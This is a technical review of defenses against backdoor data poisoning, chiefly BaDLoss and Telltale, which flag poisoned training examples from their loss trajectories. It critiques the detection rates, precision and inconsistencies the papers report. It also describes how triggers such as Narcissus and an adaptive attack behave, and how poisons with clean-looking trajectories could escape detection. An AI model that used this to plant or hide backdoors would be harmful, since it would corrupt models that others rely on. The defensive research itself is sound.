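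Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that MAP-D can't separate two types of example with similar trajectories. A defender against poisoning also has no probes for an unknown attack. Inserting homemade poisons as probes would not solve this, since their trajectories would depend on the trigger and the poisoning rate, which the defender doesn't know. BaDLoss therefore uses only clean probes. This means it can't identify why an example is unusual, and it may not distinguish between poisoned, mislabeled and rare examples.

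### From trajectories to a filtered dataset

BaDLoss has six steps:

1. Include 250 verified clean examples in the training set.
2. Train a model on the whole set for 30% of the usual number of epochs, and record the loss on every example after each one. This means 30 epochs for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, 75 for Imagenette and 15 for ImageNet.
3. Discard any epoch in which the average training loss is more than twice its average over the last three retained epochs.
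4. For every other example, find the 50 verified examples with the nearest trajectories and compute the mean logarithm of the distances to them.
5. Delete the 40% of examples with the highest values.
6. Train a new model from scratch on the rest.

With $\mathbf{s}_i$ for the example's trajectory and $\mathbf{g}$ for the trajectories of its 50 nearest verified examples, the score in step 4 is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{\mathbf{g}} \ln\big(\lVert \mathbf{s}_i - \mathbf{g}\rVert_2 + 10^{-8}\big).$$

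The small constant avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The logarithm gives more weight to close matches, so one distance of 0.1 and one of 10 produce the same score as two distances of 1. It is unclear how much this weighting matters. In an earlier version of the paper, Alex and colleagues gave the formula without the logarithm but reported the same BaDLoss results for simultaneous attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

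Step 3 is necessary because the average loss often jumped when a dataset contained several attacks, as it did on CIFAR-10 in epochs 2 and 21. The Euclidean distance squares each difference, so a difference of 1 in a single epoch counts as much as differences of 0.2 in 25 epochs, and one bad epoch could dominate the score. Alex and colleagues believe that the remaining instability still harms detection.

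BaDLoss should find slowly learned poisons more readily than quickly learned ones. In the six-epoch example from the first section, the backdoored example is 0.55 from the clean one, and the mislabeled example is 1.53 from it. Loss can't fall below zero, so an example that the model learns at once can differ from a clean one by no more than the clean one's own loss, while an example that it learns late can have a far higher loss. The nearest verified examples to an easy poison are also likely to be the easiest of the 250, which reduces the distance further. Difficult clean images may therefore rank above quickly learned poisons.

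The verified examples need a trustworthy source. If a defender picked 250 images at random from a dataset with a poisoning rate of 8%, about 20 would be poisoned. A person checking them could spot wrong labels but might miss a pattern that contributes only 2.5% of each pixel's value, as one of the triggers in these experiments does.

The method adds little computation. An extra pass to record the losses takes about a third as much computation as an epoch of training, so the first stage on CIFAR-10 takes about as much as 40 epochs. Training for 100 epochs on the remaining 60% of the data takes as much as 60 epochs on all of it, so the total is roughly the same as training once on the full dataset.

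### Fast learning, slow learning and the poisoning rate

Alex and colleagues recorded average loss trajectories for seven attacks on CIFAR-10, one attack at a time. All seven differed from the clean average, but the network learned some poisons faster than clean images and others more slowly. With Narcissus, a clean-label attack that put an optimized trigger on only 25 images, the loss on poisoned images was higher than on clean ones until epoch 10 and lower afterwards. Gao and colleagues report a conflicting curve, which the next section describes.

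The results of a filter that used the loss at a single epoch would depend heavily on which epoch it used, because the Narcissus images look hard at epoch 5, normal around epoch 10 and easy at epoch 20. Averaging the loss over all epochs would not help much, because the early and late differences would partly cancel, whereas both increase a Euclidean distance. Alex and colleagues describe the ranking in Anti-Backdoor Learning, which treats low loss at one fixed epoch as suspicious, as a special case of BaDLoss with a one-point trajectory.

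When all seven attacks were in the dataset together, images with a single altered pixel had higher loss than clean ones throughout training. Images with a high-frequency pattern and Narcissus images started with higher loss than clean ones and ended with lower loss. The loss of images with a small patch stayed fairly close to that of clean ones.

*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) likewise says that earlier work observed fast learning of poisons mainly in the first epochs and did not consider different types of attack. The claim about attack types seems too strong for Anti-Backdoor Learning, which covered nine attacks, although its loss curves for them all came from a poisoning rate of 10%.

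The poisoning rate can reverse the direction for a single trigger. On CIFAR-10, images with the random-noise pattern were much harder to learn than clean ones at a low rate, and easier at a sufficiently high one. The linear model from the earlier sections also gives the rate at which the direction changes. In that example, the patched cat labeled "dog" had a similarity of 0.2 to every other patched image and 0.1 to every clean cat. With $n$ patched images and $c$ clean cats, one pass over the data at the start of training moves the gap between its logits for "dog" and "cat" by about

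$$(0.2\,n - 0.1\,c)\,\eta$$

toward its assigned label. For a clean cat, the gap moves toward "cat" by about $0.1\,c\,\eta$, if one ignores the small effect of the patched cats. The two speeds are equal when $n = c$. If the attacker takes the same number of images from each of the ten classes, this happens at about 4,500 patched images, a poisoning rate of 9%. Below that rate the gap moves more slowly for the patched cat, and above it more quickly.

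The 9% figure depends on invented similarities, and real triggers would have different crossing points. Near such a point, though, poisoned and clean images have much the same trajectories, so distance is of little use for telling them apart. Alex and colleagues concede that an attacker could escape detection by making poisons with clean-looking trajectories, but they reply that finding such poisons would take several training runs and probably be impractical.

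Khaddaj and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature without any information about the structure of the training data. Their method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. BaDLoss needs only the weaker assumption that poisoned examples have unusual loss trajectories, but it also needs verified clean examples to show what normal trajectories look like.

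Even the weaker assumption may fail under other kinds of training. Alex and colleagues expect BaDLoss to be much less effective with contrastive learning, in which a network learns from unlabeled images by matching altered copies of the same image. They cite a 2023 study by Li and colleagues (not the group behind Anti-Backdoor Learning) in which clean and backdoored examples behaved much more alike under contrastive learning.

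### Several attacks at once

Most studies of backdoor defenses test one attack at a time, but data from the web could contain several attacks, by one person or by many. Alex and colleagues therefore combined seven attacks on CIFAR-10, six on GTSRB, and five each on Imagenette and ImageNet, with at most one trigger per image. On the three smaller datasets, the combination lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the network learned nearly all the backdoors well.

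The attacks also affected one another. On GTSRB, the single-pixel attack succeeded 1.00% of the time alone and 93.11% of the time alongside the others. Alex and colleagues suggest that the patch attack, whose trigger was in the same corner, trained the network to use that part of the image. On CIFAR-10, the single-pixel attack's success rate instead fell from 67.12% alone to 34.97% in combination.

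The table gives results for the simultaneous attacks, with attack success rates averaged over all attacks on a dataset.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, BaDLoss | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 8% | 81.12% | 7.98% | 91.76% | 88.43% |
| GTSRB | about 10% | 89.24% | 10.29% | 97.09% | 94.75% |
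| Imagenette | about 9% | 72.81% | 19.17% | 90.85% | 85.58% |
| ImageNet-1k | 0.28% | 88.57% | 15.61% | 57.99% | 54.49% |

The eight other defenses left much higher average attack success rates: 63.44% on CIFAR-10, 74.83% on GTSRB and 41.74% on Imagenette. Only one came close to BaDLoss on GTSRB, with an attack success rate of 9.66%, but it reduced clean accuracy to 71.98%.

Several defenses fail here because they rely on a contrast that disappears when there are many attacks. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the smallest pattern that makes a network assign every image to a given class, and flags the class if this pattern is much smaller than the median for all classes. When attackers target many classes, the median falls too and no class stands out. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, Neural Cleanse's results were identical to those without a defense. A fixed quota for low-loss images has a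 different weakness, since the attack that the network learns fastest can fill all of it.

The averages for BaDLoss include some attacks that it did little to stop. On CIFAR-10, six of the seven attacks had success rates below 8%, but the clean-label attack with sinusoidal stripes still succeeded 33.52% of the time. On GTSRB, the high-frequency pattern succeeded 49.32% of the time. On Imagenette, the stripes succeeded 53.18% of the time and the patch 35.56%. Imagenette has only about 9,500 training images, which may make the trajectories noisier.

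Alex and colleagues give a detection rate only for GTSRB, where BaDLoss deleted 95.1% of the poisoned images, compared with the 40% that random deletion would have removed. The remaining poisoned images made up about 0.5% of the original dataset. The high-frequency attack alone had poisoned 1% of the dataset, so BaDLoss must have removed at least about half of that attack's images, yet the attack still worked on half of the test images.

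### The size of the cut

Alex and colleagues compared several deletion percentages on CIFAR-10, chose 40%, and used it for the other datasets. The next table shows how smaller and larger percentages performed against simultaneous attacks.

| Share deleted | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | GTSRB: clean accuracy | GTSRB: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.33% | 82.24% | 96.84% | 48.16% |
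| 20% | 90.95% | 60.24% | 97.59% | 35.94% |
| 30% | 89.88% | 33.25% | 96.06% | 24.47% |
| 40% | 88.43% | 11.35% | 94.75% | 10.53% |
| 50% | 85.75% | 6.39% | 91.45% | 4.96% |

For CIFAR-10, the 11.35% in this table conflicts with the 7.98% in the main results. Nearly all of the difference comes from the random-noise attack, which the paper lists at 29.69% in this table and 6.16% in the main results, without an explanation. That attack's success rate also varied widely with the network, from 3.26% for ResNet18 to 77.53% for the slightly larger ResNet34. A difference of a few points between defenses is therefore weak evidence that one is better than the other.

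BaDLoss may owe much of its advantage on CIFAR-10 to deleting more images than its competitors. Spectral Signatures deleted 15% of the dataset and lowered the average attack success rate to 46.36%. When BaDLoss deleted 20%, it lowered the rate only to 60.24%, with almost the same clean accuracy. The trajectories clearly helped on GTSRB, however, where BaDLoss deleted only 10% and reached 48.16%, compared with 80.79% for Spectral Signatures at 15%. Alex and colleagues did not test the other methods with a 40% cut.

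The order in which attacks disappeared on CIFAR-10 is consistent with distance detecting slowly learned poisons more easily. Removing 20% of the training data nearly eliminated the single-pixel attack, whose images had high loss throughout training. The patch attack, whose images resembled clean ones, still succeeded 41.32% of the time after 30% was removed.

A real defender could not use a table like this to choose how much data to delete, because measuring attack success requires knowing the trigger. Alex and colleagues suggest setting a maximum acceptable loss of clean accuracy and deleting as much data as that limit allows. This limits the damage to the model but does not show whether the backdoors are gone.

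### One attack at a time

BaDLoss had mixed results against single attacks. The table gives the average success rate over separate tests of each attack.

| Dataset | No defense | BaDLoss | Neural Cleanse | Low-loss deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.20% | 4.02% | 55.58% | 81.34% |
| GTSRB | 74.41% | 32.70% | 9.72% | 45.45% |
| Imagenette | 74.04% | 13.05% | 65.87% | 70.97% |

On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, BaDLoss had the lowest average attack success rate of all the defenses. On GTSRB, it did much worse than Neural Cleanse, which reduced four of the six attacks to below 0.5% and lowered accuracy less. BaDLoss left the random-noise attack at 67.26% and two others at about 34%. Oddly, it did better on GTSRB when all the attacks were present at once, and Alex and colleagues do not explain why.

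BaDLoss also failed to reduce the stripe attack's success rate on either CIFAR-10 (18.90% without a defense, 19.92% with it) or GTSRB (56.95% and 60.70%). The network can learn these clean-label images from their content, so their loss trajectories may not look unusual. On Imagenette, where the stripes were twice as strong, BaDLoss reduced the success rate from 79.35% to 30.60%.

The CIFAR-10 figures for this attack are hard to interpret because Alex and colleagues doubled the strength of the stripes at test time and did not report a success rate for a clean model. The stronger stripes could cause some errors even in a model without a backdoor, so part of the remaining 20% may not be due to poisoning.

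The last column of the table shows a retest of a modified version of Anti-Backdoor Learning. Alex and colleagues found the method's unlearning stage unstable, so they deleted the 15% of images with the lowest loss and retrained. This failed on CIFAR-10, where the patch attack still succeeded 92.36% of the time. Most of the attacks tested poisoned only 1% of the images, probably too few to find by low loss. The retest is good evidence against cleaning a dataset by low loss alone, but weaker evidence against the original method, which needs to find only some of the poisoned images.

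### What a 40% cut costs

A large fixed cut limits precision, however good the ranking is. If a filter deletes a share $q$ of the dataset and the poisoning rate is $r$, with $r$ below $q$, then

$$\text{precision} \le \frac{r}{q},$$

and it reaches this limit only if it deletes every poisoned example. The table applies this to BaDLoss.

| Dataset and attack | Images deleted | Poisoned images in the dataset | Highest possible precision |
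|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seven attacks | 20,000 | about 4,000 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, one attack at 1% | 20,000 | 500 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus alone | 20,000 | 25 | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, five attacks | 480,000 | about 3,400 | 0.7% |

The first row uses the overall rate of about 8% that Alex and colleagues state. The rates they list for the individual attacks add up to about 6%, which would lower the limit to 15%. On ImageNet, BaDLoss deleted at least 140 clean images for every poisoned one.

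The retrained model loses less accuracy than these figures suggest. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by 3.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with single attacks, it fell from 91.89% to 85.05% on average. This is still a considerable loss, probably because BaDLoss deletes many difficult images. Removal experiments by Toneva and colleagues suggest that difficult images matter more for accuracy than easy ones.

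With seven simultaneous attacks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell less, to 88.43%, although 30,000 images remained in both cases. The noisier trajectories may have made the deletions more random, so that more of the difficult clean images were kept. BaDLoss would still delete 40% of a dataset without any poison, and accuracy would probably fall about as much as in the single-attack tests, where nearly all the deleted images were clean.

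Alex and colleagues suggest that a defender could combine the BaDLoss ranking with unlearning instead of deletion. Unlearning would require a small set of mostly poisons, and the top of the ranking may not provide one. On CIFAR-10 with seven attacks, deleting the highest-ranked 10% did not reduce the average attack success rate. These 5,000 images may have included some poisons, but too few for their removal to matter.

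### Small classes

BaDLoss removes a larger share of clean images from small classes than from large ones. In the test with six attacks on GTSRB, it rejected 52.5% of the clean images in the smallest tenth of the classes (140 images on average) and 25.5% in the largest tenth (1,298 on average). At these rates, a class of 140 clean images shrinks to about 67 and one of 1,298 to about 967, so the larger class grows from about nine times the size of the smaller one to more than fourteen times. Overall clean accuracy was 94.75%, but the model could still perform poorly on a rare traffic sign.

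Alex and colleagues suspect that a network's loss on small classes is erratic because it has so few images to learn from. The choice of verified examples may make this worse. If 250 examples are spread over 43 classes, each class gets fewer than six on average, and a random sample would contain even fewer from the smallest classes. On ImageNet, 250 examples could cover at most a quarter of the 1,000 classes.

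Rare examples have unusual trajectories in other datasets too. Siddiqui and colleagues used MAP-D to find images from minority groups in bird and face photographs, and it did as well as or better than a method that looks for images the network learns slowly. They could do this because they supplied known minority examples for comparison. BaDLoss has only a general sample of clean images, so it can mistake a rare image for a poisoned one. Alex and colleagues suggest verifying a minimum number of examples from each class, but they have not tested whether this protects small classes without letting more poison through.

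## Telltale and the frequency spectrum of late losses

BaDLoss needs 250 examples verified as clean. Gao and colleagues designed Telltale for defenders who have none, such as a company that buys data from many contributors, checks it once and sells it to model developers. Telltale records the loss on every example during an ordinary training run and keeps only the losses from epochs after the model has stopped improving. It then looks for a group of examples whose losses behave differently from the rest. Like BaDLoss, it does not assume that poisoned examples have especially high or low losses.

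### Loss curves for three attacks

Gao and colleagues first recorded the average loss on poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images under three attacks. Two of the attacks, one universal and one partial, used the same trigger, a white square in the bottom right corner of images with changed labels. Under the universal attack, the loss on poisoned images was always lower than on clean ones. Under the partial attack, the two loss curves overlapped, and the poisoned loss was often higher. Until about epoch 50, the poisoned loss also varied more from epoch to epoch under the partial attack than under the universal one, and after that it varied less.

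The third attack was Narcissus, a clean-label attack, again with 25 poisoned images (0.05% of the dataset). The loss on these images stayed above the loss on clean images for all 400 epochs. A filter for low early loss would therefore work only against the first of the three attacks.

In the main experiment on partial backdoors, 500 airplane images with the square had the label "automobile", while 1,000 images from other classes had the square but kept their correct labels. So two thirds of the images with the square trained the network not to rely on it alone, which probably explains the higher loss.

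It is unclear which network produced the first two curves. The paper says VGG16, but Gao and colleagues label the same curves ResNet18 in their conference slides.

### Conflicting curves for Narcissus

Alex and colleagues found instead that the loss on Narcissus images dropped below the clean loss after epoch 10. The two groups trained their networks very differently.

| | Alex and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
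|---|---|---|
| Loss on poisoned images | Above clean until epoch 10, then below | Above clean throughout |
| Network | ResNet50 | ResNet18 |
| Images per batch | 128 | 4 |
| Updates per epoch | 391 | 12,500 |
| Epochs in the loss curve | 50 | 400 |
| Clean accuracy after full training | 87.57% | 93.11% |
| Attack success rate after full training | 75.60% | 98.02% |

Longer training does not explain the conflict by itself. The 50 epochs that Alex and colleagues plotted contain about 19,500 updates, fewer than two epochs of Gao and colleagues' experiment. The curves in the Alex plot crossed after about 3,900 updates, less than a third of the way through Gao and colleagues' first epoch. If only the number of updates mattered, Gao and colleagues should have seen a lower poisoned loss from the first epoch onward.

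The small batches may matter more. Updates computed from four images are noisy, and a network trained this way could keep forgetting a few individual images. A single image with a loss of 5 adds 0.2 to an average over 25 images. Late in training, when the average clean loss is close to zero, that could be enough to raise the poisoned curve above the clean one.

The two groups may also have used different labels. In their August 2024 preprint, Alex and colleagues list Narcissus among the attacks that change labels, but the 2025 published version calls it a clean-label attack. If the images behind their curve had changed labels, those images would have started out like mislabeled ones and become easy once the network learned the trigger, which is the pattern Alex and colleagues reported. Settling the matter would require running both training setups on the same 25 images.

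BaDLoss and Telltale both worked against Narcissus, although BaDLoss examined the first 30 epochs of training and Telltale examined epochs 378 to 400. BaDLoss reduced the attack's success rate from 75.60% to 0.72%, and Telltale found 24 of the 25 poisoned images.

### From losses to clusters

Telltale has four steps:

1. Train a model and record the loss on every example after each epoch. Once the loss on a separate validation set has barely changed for several epochs, treat the model as converged, continue for a predetermined number of epochs, and discard all the losses from before convergence.
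2. Compress each remaining trajectory with an autoencoder, a network that learns to turn its input into a shorter list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the original. This one is an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one value at a time.
3. Apply a Fourier transform to the compressed trajectory.
4. Cluster the results and remove the examples that fall outside the main group.

In tests of four dirty-label triggers on CIFAR-10, the first step kept 25 to 34 of the 120 epochs. Gao and colleagues found that the relative difference between poisoned and clean losses is larger after convergence, even though both are small by then. Early losses probably also interfere with the second step. An autoencoder is trained to minimize its reconstruction error, and if the trajectory includes early losses of 2 or 3, reproducing them reduces that error far more than reproducing later differences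 of a few hundredths.

The Fourier transform describes a series by how strongly it fluctuates at each frequency. For losses $s_0, \ldots, s_{T-1}$ it is

$$X_k = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s_t\, e^{-2\pi i k t/T}, \qquad k = 0, \ldots, T-1.$$

Each $X_k$ is a complex number. Its size, the amplitude, measures the strength of a fluctuation that repeats $k$ times over the series, and its angle, the phase, gives the timing of that fluctuation's peaks. The value for $k=0$ is the sum of the losses. The table shows three invented trajectories with the same average loss of 0.10.

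| Trajectory | Losses in four epochs | Amplitudes for k = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Phase for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | none |
| Fluctuating | 0.15, 0.05, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.4, 0, 0.2, 0 | 0° |
| Fluctuating, one epoch later | 0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.4, 0, 0.2, 0 | 180° |

The Euclidean distance between the two fluctuating series is 0.2, but each is only 0.1 from the steady one. A method that compares raw losses would therefore place the steady example between the other two. The two fluctuating series have identical amplitudes, which differ from those of the steady series, so comparing amplitudes could help if poisoned examples fluctuate to a similar degree but at different times. Gao and colleagues compared amplitude and phase on two-dimensional maps of the data. They found that amplitude separated most of the poison, phase alone did worse, and both together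 did best.

The transform multiplies the distance between any two series by the same factor, $\sqrt{T}$. Relative distances stay the same, so the transform alone does not make groups easier to separate. Any improvement must come from treating amplitude and phase as separate coordinates, or from the change in scale relative to the fixed clustering radius.

The frequencies are also hard to interpret, because Telltale transforms the autoencoder's output instead of the losses. The numbers in that output need not follow the order of the epochs, so a high frequency in the final spectrum does not necessarily mean that the loss rose and fell quickly.

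DBSCAN, the clustering method, groups points in dense regions. With the settings used here, a point is a core point if at least four points lie within a distance of 5. Core points within this distance of each other join the same cluster, together with their neighbors. A point with no core point that close is an outlier. A defender does not have to choose the number of clusters in advance, which helps when they don't know whether the dataset contains any poison. Gao and colleagues do not state how to decide which clusters are poisoned, but presumably the largest one counts as clean.

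### Whether the cutoff needs trusted data

The first step requires validation examples, and Gao and colleagues do not say where a defender without clean data should get them. The defender could probably take them from the same untrusted dataset without knowing which are clean, because the cutoff depends only on when the average loss levels off. Suppose 1% of the validation examples are poisoned, and their average loss falls from 3.0 to zero while the loss on the others stays constant. The overall average then falls by 0.03, which might delay the cutoff if the threshold is very strict.

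The effect of a poisoned validation set is still untested. Gao and colleagues report no run with one, and their experiments may have used CIFAR-10's clean test set for validation. A defender could also avoid the problem by keeping a fixed number of epochs from the end of training.

### Detection rates and false positives

Gao and colleagues tested Telltale on images, sound, text and one task without classes. The precision column in the table is calculated from the other three columns with the formula from the first section.

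| Data and attack | Poisoning rate | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, blended picture | 1% | 99.75% | 0.14% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, warped image (WaNet) | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, different trigger for each image (ISSBA) | 1% | 97.20% | 0.23% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% | 7% |
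| CIFAR-10, partial backdoor | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% | 76% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, patch | 1% | 98.42% | 0.07% | 93% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, blended picture | 1% | 99.75% | 0.12% | 89% |
| ImageNet, partial backdoor | 1% | 98.65% | 0.75% | 57% |
| Spoken commands, cough | 3% | 97.32% | 0.13% | 96% |
| Spoken digits, noise | 1% | 94.65% | 0.27% | 78% |
| Movie reviews, misspelled word | 3% | 99.42% | 0.17% | 95% |
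| Questions in six categories, added word | 1% | 95.44% | 0.38% | 72% |
| Age estimation from faces, white square | 1% | 100% | 0.04% | 96% |

These detection rates are high across many kinds of data. The last row is unusual because the model predicts a number, age. About 41 of the 4,113 photographs had a white square and a false age label of 50, and Telltale found them all while flagging about two clean photographs.

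The result for the partial backdoor shows that Telltale does more than detect the square. The 1,000 correctly labeled images with the square apparently counted as clean. The false positive rate corresponds to only about 150 images, so Telltale did not flag at least 85% of those 1,000.

For a patch on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, Telltale's detection rate hardly depended on the poisoning rate, rising from 98.30% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned to 99.45% at 5%. The false positive rate fell from 0.22% to 0.17%. Gao and colleagues conclude that Telltale works regardless of the poisoning rate, which fairly describes its detection rate within that range. However, precision rose from 69% to 97%, almost entirely because more of the data was poisoned.

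Telltale also worked with larger networks. For the patch attack, it detected 98.78% of the poisoned images with ResNet50 and 99.03% with ResNet152. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a network on only 5,000 images, 250 of which were poisoned, Telltale detected 99.50% of the poisoned images with a false positive rate of 0.51%.

On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset whose classes vary greatly in size, Telltale detected 99.15% of the images for a partial backdoor and wrongly flagged 0.18% of the clean ones. This is far better than BaDLoss did on the same dataset, where small classes lost more than half of their clean images. However, Gao and colleagues give no false positive rates for individual classes, so the errors could be concentrated in the small ones.

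The abstract claims a detection rate of at least 95.52% and a false positive rate of at most 0.61% in all evaluations, but several of the paper's results fall outside these limits. Telltale detected less than 95.52% of the poison among the spoken digits and the questions. Its false positive rate was 0.75% on ImageNet, 1.24% on a version of CIFAR-10 without poison, and 1.97% under an adaptive attack. The 95.52% figure comes from a chart of the Narcissus results, but the text gives 96.00%. Only 96.00% corresponds to a whole number of images out of 25, although 95.52% could be an average over several runs.

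### Precision when poison is rare

In the Narcissus test, Telltale flagged 24 poisoned images and about 305 clean ones, so its precision was about 7%. In the test of the patch attack at a 1% poisoning rate, it flagged nearly all of the 500 poisoned images and only about 84 clean ones, which gives the 86% precision in the table.

Most of the difference comes from the number of poisoned images. If Telltale had performed as well on 25 patched images as it did on 500, it would have flagged about 85 clean images alongside them, for a precision of 23%.

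Deleting all 329 flagged images would do little harm, since they make up less than 1% of the dataset. But a company may also want to know whether someone has poisoned its data, and it cannot tell this from the number of flags when the poison is rare. On the clean version of CIFAR-10, a false positive rate of 1.24% produces about 620 flags, nearly twice as many as in the dataset poisoned with Narcissus.

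Records of who supplied each image could help identify an attacker. Suppose 100 contributors each supply 500 images, and one of them supplies all 25 poisoned images. If the false positives are spread evenly, Telltale flags about three images from each honest contributor and 27 from the attacker. The attacker would stand out despite the low overall precision, unless the poisoned images came from many accounts.

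The Narcissus result also depends on training settings that a defender might not choose. Gao and colleagues trained for 400 epochs with batches of four images in this test, compared with 120 epochs for the other CIFAR-10 attacks. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect cannot tailor the training to it. There is no reported result for Narcissus with 120 epochs of training.

### Missed poison and wrongly flagged images

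Telltale missed 67 of the 2,500 WaNet images and 14 of the 500 ISSBA images. Gao and colleagues found that the trained network did not assign 40 of the 67 missed WaNet images and 9 of the 14 missed ISSBA images to the attacker's target class, so about 60% of the missed images had no backdoor effect in that network. They claim that none of the missed images has a backdoor effect, but the network did assign the other 27 WaNet images and 5 ISSBA images to the target class.

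The missed images might behave differently after retraining, since a poisoned image that has no effect on one network may still affect the next. The experiments on forgetting also suggest that images that are hard to retain can contribute more to a backdoor than easy ones. But there are probably too few missed images here to matter. The remaining WaNet images would make up about 0.14% of the cleaned dataset, and Gao and colleagues found that WaNet does not reach a high success rate even when it poisons 1% of the images.

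Telltale does not report attack success rates after deleting the flagged images and retraining, so the effect of the poisoned images it missed can only be inferred. The SEEP results showed that a few missed examples can be enough for an attack to work, so a success rate after retraining would be more informative than the detection rate alone.

Telltale wrongly flagged 104 clean images in the WaNet test and 113 in the ISSBA test, and the network misclassified about 59% of each group. Gao and colleagues regard these images as similar to noise. Some may be mislabeled, while others may be rare or ambiguous pictures that are useful for training.

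Telltale's low false positive rates may not carry over as well to messier data. Standard CIFAR-10 has few labeling errors, but a dataset assembled from many contributors could have several percent. If the network has not memorized those wrong labels by the end of training, their losses will remain unusual and Telltale may flag them. Removing mislabeled examples could be useful, but flagging them would make it harder to identify deliberate poisoning. Gao and colleagues did not test datasets with added labeling errors.

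### What happens without each step

Gao and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time in tests of a universal backdoor on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18.

| Version | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| All epochs kept | 90.21% | 2.13% |
| No autoencoder | 85.17% | 35.30% |
| No Fourier transform | 83.30% | 40.10% |
| Neither autoencoder nor transform | 68.50% | 47.12% |

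Keeping the early epochs reduced performance the least here, but it had a larger effect on Narcissus, where detection fell from 96.00% to 84.00% and the false positive rate rose from 0.61% to 4.34%. At those rates, Telltale would flag about 2,170 clean images along with 21 poisoned ones.

Without the Fourier transform, the method is practically useless because it flags 40.10% of the clean images, which gives a precision of about 2% at a poisoning rate of 1%. This shows that the later steps depend on the transform, but not that poisoned examples have a characteristic frequency. Removing the transform also changes the scale of the data, and Gao and colleagues do not say whether they adjusted the clustering radius to compensate. A fairer test would use the best radius for each version.

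The choice of clustering method matters most on clean data. K-means, which divides data into a preset number of groups, detected 97.12% of the poison with two groups. But it split a clean dataset in two and flagged 50.97% of it. Hierarchical clustering, which builds groups by merging similar points, detected all the poison and flagged 42.84% of the clean dataset.

### Comparison with ASSET and CT

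Gao and colleagues compared Telltale with two detectors from 2023 that need some clean data. ASSET first trains a model to have low loss on clean examples, then raises the loss on the whole suspicious dataset. The two steps roughly cancel out for clean examples, but poisoned ones end up with high loss.

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) introduces confusion training (CT), which adds randomly labeled clean images to the training data so that the model cannot learn the usual connection between an image's content and its label. Examples whose labels the model can still predict are therefore likely to contain a trigger. The paper reports that CT outperformed 14 other defenses in tests with 14 types of attack.

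The next table shows how the three methods performed on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false positive rate. The partial backdoor's poisoning rate is 2% in this table.

| Test | ASSET | CT | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 90.72%, 1.46% | 12.00%, 8.31% | 96.00%, 0.61% |
| Partial backdoor | 73.38%, 37.52% | 96.80%, 2.35% | 97.55%, 0.45% |
| Adaptive attack | 65.34%, 24.61% | 93.45%, 4.90% | 95.33%, 1.97% |
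| No poison | 37.02% false positives | 6.59% false positives | 1.24% false positives |

Telltale did best in every test, even though it was the only method without clean examples, but its lead in detection over the stronger rival was small. It beat ASSET by about one image on Narcissus and CT by less than one percentage point on the partial backdoor. Its advantage in false positives was clearer. On the clean dataset, Telltale flagged about 620 images, compared with about 3,300 for CT and 18,500 for ASSET.

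ASSET's result on clean data follows from its design, which assumes that the dataset contains poison. CT found only 3 of the 25 Narcissus images, perhaps because its model had too few examples to learn the trigger.

The adaptive attack makes poisoned and clean images look alike in a network's internal features, and it had already evaded Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering. Without a defense, it succeeded 73.80% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Telltale found 143 of the 150 poisoned images, but it also flagged about 980 clean ones, so its precision was about 13%.

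This result shows that loss trajectories can reveal poison that is hard to find in internal features. It is weaker evidence of how Telltale would perform against an attacker who knows how it works, because the attack was not designed to imitate clean loss trajectories. Gao and colleagues report no test against such an attacker, and neither do Alex and colleagues for BaDLoss.

Gao and colleagues also did not test the other methods based on training dynamics. They did not run BaDLoss or HARVEY, and they excluded Anti-Backdoor Learning because earlier papers had found it weaker than ASSET and CT. Telltale detected far more poison per deleted clean image than BaDLoss did in its own experiments, but the two methods were tested on different attacks and networks. Telltale also had the benefit of a complete training run, while BaDLoss used less than a third of one.

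### Outside checks

A committee at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, which published Telltale, checked the code and recognized the results as reproduced. The check covered one experiment, the partial backdoor on CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues supplied processed data, so reviewers could run the compression, transform and clustering without first training a network on poisoned images. The check confirms that these later steps work as described on those data, but a full replication would also have to produce new loss trajectories.

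A few searches found no independent replication or published criticism of Telltale from 2025 or 2026. The most useful replication would train the same network with the same settings on data poisoned by each attack, including Narcissus, and on a dataset with ordinary labeling errors. It would then measure attack success after retraining.

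## Cumulative entropy and the selection of clean examples

A defender can also give up on finding every poisoned example and look only for enough clean data to train on. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) proposes such a method, called ABCS. A coreset is a smaller subset of a training set that trains a model to about the same accuracy as the full set. Zhao and Wressnegger designed their earlier method, HARVEY, to recover as much of the clean data as possible, and each clean-looking poison it accepted could help restore the backdoor. ABCS discards many easy clean images along with the poisons, because those images aren't needed to train the model. In their conference slides, Zhao and Wressnegger argue that such an imprecise split is more robust than a precise one.

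BaDLoss also trains its final model on little more than half of the data. It keeps the examples with the most ordinary loss trajectories, whereas ABCS keeps those with the least certain predictions.

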